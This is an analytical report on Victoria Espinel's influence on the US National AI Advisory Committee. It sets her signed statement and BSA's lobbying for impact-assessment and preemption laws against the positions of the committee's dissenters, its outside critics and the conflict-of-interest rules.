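The evidence of Espinel's influence is much stronger for the committee's next international recommendation. She said at the July 2023 event that her group had finalized it the day before, when the committee held a public meeting. NAIAC published it in August. In it, the committee urged the federal government to ensure that global AI gatherings include emerging economies, and to approach those countries directly if that isn't possible. Espinel said that good conversations were already taking place in the G7, in the OECD and between the US and the EU,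 and that emerging economies needed a voice in them. She also thought governments had only six to twelve months to act together before the interest created by ChatGPT faded.

Within four months, in November 2023, the United Kingdom hosted a major summit on AI safety. The countries that endorsed its declaration included Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. Espinel's group wanted this kind of guest list, but the British government sent the invitations, so the committee can't claim much credit.

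Governments' priorities then shifted. At their 2025 summit in Canada, the G7 leaders issued a statement on AI and prosperity that included a roadmap for adoption. The Atlantic Council saw the statement as part of a wider move away from safety. The US took a similar position at a 2026 United Nations dialogue on AI governance. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the US participated at the working level, and Katie Strickland, a White House science adviser, emphasized adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty.

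The dialogue followed six months of consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Only governments put capacity-building first, which means helping countries develop their own skills and resources. Most other groups put safety first. One session was about making different national approaches work together. According to the United Nations transcript, a speaker from the World Intellectual Property Organization argued that this requires neither a single model of governance nor lower standards. The committee had made a similar case for taking the AI RMF abroad.

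## How did Espinel's position compare with her industry's and with the dissenters'?

Espinel's views were close to those of her association, BSA, except that BSA had wanted binding AI legislation since 2021 and she did not mention legislation in the statement she signed for the Year 1 report. The four dissenting members asked for legislation in the same part of the report, and they wanted laws that went well beyond BSA's proposals.

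### Her signed statement

NAIAC let members add personal statements at the back of the report. In hers, Espinel wrote that AI was already useful in fields from healthcare to agriculture, but its future success would depend on public trust. She argued that the AI RMF gave companies specific ways to earn that trust, so the government should use the framework itself and spur companies to adopt it. She pointed to the report's proposed pilot programs as a start.

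This is partly a commercial argument, since people who distrust AI are less likely to buy it. Espinel wrote about minimizing AI's risks but did not mention discrimination, civil rights or the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Some members from BSA companies wrote more openly about regulation in their own statements. Christina Montgomery wrote that IBM had advocated risk-based regulation, and that companies should sometimes ask whether to build a technology at all. Sayan Chakraborty of Workday, which makes personnel and finance software, called for balanced "regulatory approaches".

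### BSA's case for a law

In June 2021, ten months before Espinel joined the committee, BSA (2021) called on governments to make companies carry out impact assessments on high-risk uses of AI. Espinel supported this in her own name, saying in a release that AIwire (2021) reprinted that industry should work with policymakers to pass legislation on AI bias. BSA also published *Confronting Bias*, voluntary guidance that it described as a flexible tool for companies.

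She made the case again in September 2023, four months after the date of the Year 1 report. Espinel (2023), in *Testimony of Victoria Espinel*, told a Senate subcommittee that best-practice guides like BSA's "are not enough, and legislation is needed". She wanted Congress to require companies to run risk management programs, assess their high-risk uses of AI every year and publicly certify that they had done so. Following the AI RMF would be one way to run such a program, so the framework itself would stay voluntary. Other witnesses at the hearing also wanted mandatory rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Should Mandate AI Guidelines for Transparency and Labeling, Say Witnesses* (2023).

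It is unclear why she left this out of her earlier statement. She may have been commenting only on what the committee had recommended, and the committee wrote mainly for the President, who cannot pass laws. But it also wrote for Congress. Its 24 actions did not include a general law requiring companies to assess high-risk AI, so on this point BSA was publicly asking for more than the committee did.

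In an impact assessment, as Espinel described it, a company identifies a system's risks, estimates how serious the harm could be and records what it did to reduce the risks. BSA (2022) had pointed out in a January filing that environmental and data protection rules already use the same method. Her best example was an algorithm that hospitals used to find patients who needed urgent care. It predicted patients' needs from what their care had cost. Black patients had historically had less access to care, so less money had been spent on them, and the algorithm gave them lower risk scores than equally sick white patients. An assessor who asked whether past cost was a fair stand-in for need could have caught the problem before any hospital used the software.

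That depends on the assessor asking the right question, and under Espinel's proposal a company could be its own assessor. She did not ask for outside audits, set a limit on how much risk could remain, or say which agency would enforce the law.

### Which uses, and whose responsibility?

Espinel's proposed law would cover AI that determines whether someone is eligible for housing, employment, credit, education, healthcare, insurance or access to public accommodations such as hotels. BSA had offered a wider test in April 2022, two weeks after her appointment. In comments on the first draft of NIST's AI RMF, the association suggested that organizations start with "consequential" systems, including those that could cause serious physical or psychological injury, threaten human rights or affect important life opportunities. That test was for setting priorities under voluntary guidance, and a legal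 duty needs clearer boundaries, so the narrower list is not necessarily a retreat.

BSA was most persistent about dividing responsibility between developers, which make AI systems, and deployers, which use them. If a bank buys software to help it decide on loans, the vendor knows what data the software was trained on, while the bank knows whether its staff check the results and whether customers complain. BSA objected that NIST's draft seemed to assume that one organization could see and control all of this. In its comments on the second draft, BSA (2022) proposed saying that deployers "are responsible for contextual decisions" about how AI systems are used.

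The distinction is sensible, and Espinel repeated it to the Senate. It also suits BSA's members, which mostly sell software to other businesses and would often be the developers. It is harder to apply when a customer adapts a vendor's system, because either company could then blame the other for a bad result. BSA recognized this and asked NIST for guidance on customized software, but did not want NIST to draw "bright lines" between the companies' responsibilities.

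The association's view on international rules was very close to the committee's. BSA told NIST in April 2022 that the AI RMF could be a common reference point and could help companies comply with other countries' laws. The committee gave much the same reasons a year later for promoting the framework abroad, though this doesn't show that either persuaded the other. In her testimony, Espinel added that the US would have a stronger voice in international talks if it passed its own law, and that time was short because the EU was about to finish the AI Act.

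### From AI bias to state laws

By 2025 BSA was concentrating on a different question, whether federal law should override ("preempt") state AI laws. That December, BSA (2025) welcomed the call for federal legislation in President Trump's executive order seeking to preempt state laws.

In BSA's *Preemption With Precision* (2026), Craig Albright, the association's head of US government relations, proposed that a federal AI law should replace only state laws on the same issue. A federal law on the safety of frontier models, the most advanced AI systems, would displace California's and New York's rules on that subject, but states could still protect consumers and workers and combat fraud. Albright thought this approach was more likely to win support from both parties than replacing every state law on AI.

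The White House seemed to want broader preemption. In March 2026 it asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that it considered unduly burdensome, while leaving some general state laws in place, according to Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026). In a statement published by BSA (2026), Espinel welcomed the proposal but again argued for precision. She listed several areas of consensus, including fraud, workforce training, access to training data and better testing. She did not include discrimination, the focus of her 2023 testimony, though she was responding to the White House's list and not writing her own.

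In a July letter, BSA (2026) urged the Senate Commerce Committee to adopt "a single national AI standard" that would preempt a patchwork of state laws. That sounds broader than what Albright had proposed in January. BSA still wanted rules based on risk and on each company's role, and it also asked for transparency requirements, machine-readable labels on content and narrow safeguards for frontier models. Its short summary of the letter does not mention impact assessments, which BSA may well still support but which were no longer its main demand. OpenAI, which was not on the member list in Espinel's 2023 testimony, had joined by January 2026, according to MLex's *Business Software Alliance calls for US AI law 'preemption with precision'* (2026). OpenAI's membership could help explain the new interest in frontier models, as could the new state laws on them.

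BSA does not speak for the whole technology industry. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, another trade group, was arguing in November 2026 for one national rulebook. By then technology companies had lost fights over preemption in the Senate and in Connecticut, and Congress was considering a federal "floor" of minimum rules that states could exceed.

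### The four dissenters

The joint dissent came from Janet Haven of Data & Society, Liz O'Sullivan of the AI risk company Vera, Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO's Technology Institute and Frank Pasquale, a law professor. Because O'Sullivan worked at a company, this was not simply a split between companies and everyone else. O'Sullivan and Haven also belonged to Espinel's working group on trust, so at least two of its eleven members thought the final report did not go far enough.

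In the version published as Data & Society's *Member Perspective*, the four dissenters wrote that they were pleased with many of the report's recommendations, which they considered useful for immediate needs. But they complained that the committee lacked a lasting set of values to work from. They had argued for basing its work on the Blueprint, and they called the report's references to the Blueprint "insufficient". They wanted the US to put civil and human rights above corporate concerns and Congress to pass new laws, starting with basic privacy protections.

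A rights-based approach can lead to different results from a risk-based one. Suppose a bank finds that its loan software wrongly rejects 2% of qualified applicants. Under the AI RMF, the bank could decide that this risk was acceptable, perhaps because its loan officers had made more mistakes. Under the Blueprint, a rejected applicant should get an explanation and, where appropriate, human review, however low the error rate. In practice the two overlap, since the AI RMF also covers fairness and transparency. Neither is binding, so the dissenters' call for legislation matters more than their choice of document.

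Despite their criticism of corporate concerns, the dissenters agreed with BSA that Congress should act and that impact assessments were needed. They disagreed about who should check the systems. The dissenters wanted audits in the public interest, with public participation and remedies for harm. BSA had asked NIST to make clear that "auditors" could be a company's own staff. It also wanted "external stakeholders" to include employees outside the team that built or deployed a system, and it thought the need to consult people outside the company should depend on the risk. Consulting everyone about a spam filter would waste time, but the dissenters have the better argument for systems that decide who gets a job or a home, because a company that checks its own work has a reason to go easy on itself.

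The dissenters were also worried about more uses of AI than Espinel was. Her 2023 list would cover software that decides whom to hire, but probably not software that only monitors employees or sets their pace of work. The dissenters wanted the committee to address that software, particularly for low-wage workers. They also named care work, public benefits and the criminal legal system, and demanded that the committee's law enforcement subcommittee meet immediately. The committee had left the criminal legal system out of its report for the subcommittee to handle, but the subcommittee had no members until April 2023, almost a year after the committee first met.

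Finally, the four wanted the public to see where members disagreed. They asked for much more public debate over the next two years.

### Outside criticism and the report's answer

The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an independent nonprofit, had asked for many of the same things before the committee finished its report. In a letter of 3 March 2023, CAIDP (2023) urged the committee to recommend:

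- laws to make algorithms more transparent and limit bias;
- legislation to put the Blueprint into effect;
- US implementation of the OECD's AI principles;
- quick action on OMB's overdue rules for federal AI;
- CAIDP's own proposals for governments, including a halt to facial recognition for mass surveillance and a binding international convention on AI.

CAIDP wanted allies to agree on legal values, not just technical standards. It considered the US–EU talks "far too narrow" because they concentrated on standards, so a plan to promote the AI RMF abroad would probably not have satisfied it.

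The letter also asked for a chance to comment on the draft recommendations. CAIDP pointed out that a federal task force on AI research had published an interim report, invited comments and received 24 responses. CAIDP also objected to using a contractor to write the recommendations. The committee heard public comments, and had received 51 written ones by March 2023, but these were general comments rather than responses to a draft.

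The report partly answers these critics. Near the start, the committee listed beliefs that match the Blueprint's five principles almost one for one: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice when a computer is making a decision, and recourse to a person. It wanted the proposed Chief Responsible AI Officer to use the Blueprint alongside the AI RMF. It also backed more money for civil rights enforcement and pressed for OMB's missing guidance.

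The committee did not give rights priority or ask Congress to turn the Blueprint into law. Its proposed technology council would have put civil rights on a par with economic and security goals. The committee thought existing civil rights laws could deal with some harms if enforcers had enough resources, according to Government Technology's *National AI Committee*. That is true of some harms, but more investigators can't enforce a right that no law provides, and the US had no comprehensive federal privacy law.

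### What the conflict-of-interest rules covered

Espinel was advising the government to promote a framework that her association, BSA, had commented on and that suited its members. BSA had compared an early draft with its own guidance and found "a high degree of overlap", so companies that already followed the guidance would have had less to change.

The ethics rules allowed this, within limits. Members served as special government employees, who are temporary or part-time advisers subject to federal conflict-of-interest law. They could not take part in a federal matter if they, a spouse, a minor child or a business partner had a financial interest in it. The same applied if an organization had such an interest and employed them, was about to employ them or had them as an officer or director. Members with a conflict had to stay out of the discussion and the vote unless an exception applied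 or the government granted a waiver.

These rules work best for specific deals. If the committee had discussed a grant to BSA, Espinel would have had to step aside. Encouraging everyone to use the AI RMF is different, because any benefit to BSA is indirect and shared with thousands of other organizations. Federal ethics regulations also have an exception that lets advisory committee members work on general policy that affects their employers only as part of a larger group. Without it, members from technology companies could hardly have advised on AI.

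The head of a trade association is still an awkward case for the rules, which apply to the finances of a committee member's employer. Espinel worked for BSA, but the companies with most at stake in AI policy were BSA's members. Four of them (IBM, Microsoft, Salesforce and Workday) also had employees on the committee. Counting Espinel, five of the 26 people behind the Year 1 report worked for BSA or one of its member companies, and three of the five were in her trust group. BSA's membership therefore had more of a presence than Espinel's single seat suggests, though it did not have a majority on the committee or in the trust group, and the companies did not necessarily agree on everything.

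The lobbying rule was also narrow. The leader of an organization that lobbies can truthfully certify that she is not a registered lobbyist if other people are registered to lobby for it. Financial disclosure can reveal investments and outside income, but Espinel's most important potential conflict was her job, which was already public knowledge. She disclosed both roles in her Senate testimony, where a footnote states that she sat on the committee but was speaking for BSA.

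The separation was less clear among staff. The committee thanked Shaundra Watson, who signed BSA's September 2022 comments to NIST, for helping make its work and report possible, but did not explain what she did. Help from members' colleagues was apparently normal, since the committee also thanked Christie Lawrence and Isaac Cui, Daniel Ho's co-authors. The committee described the rules on stepping aside as applying to members and did not mention the staff who helped them.
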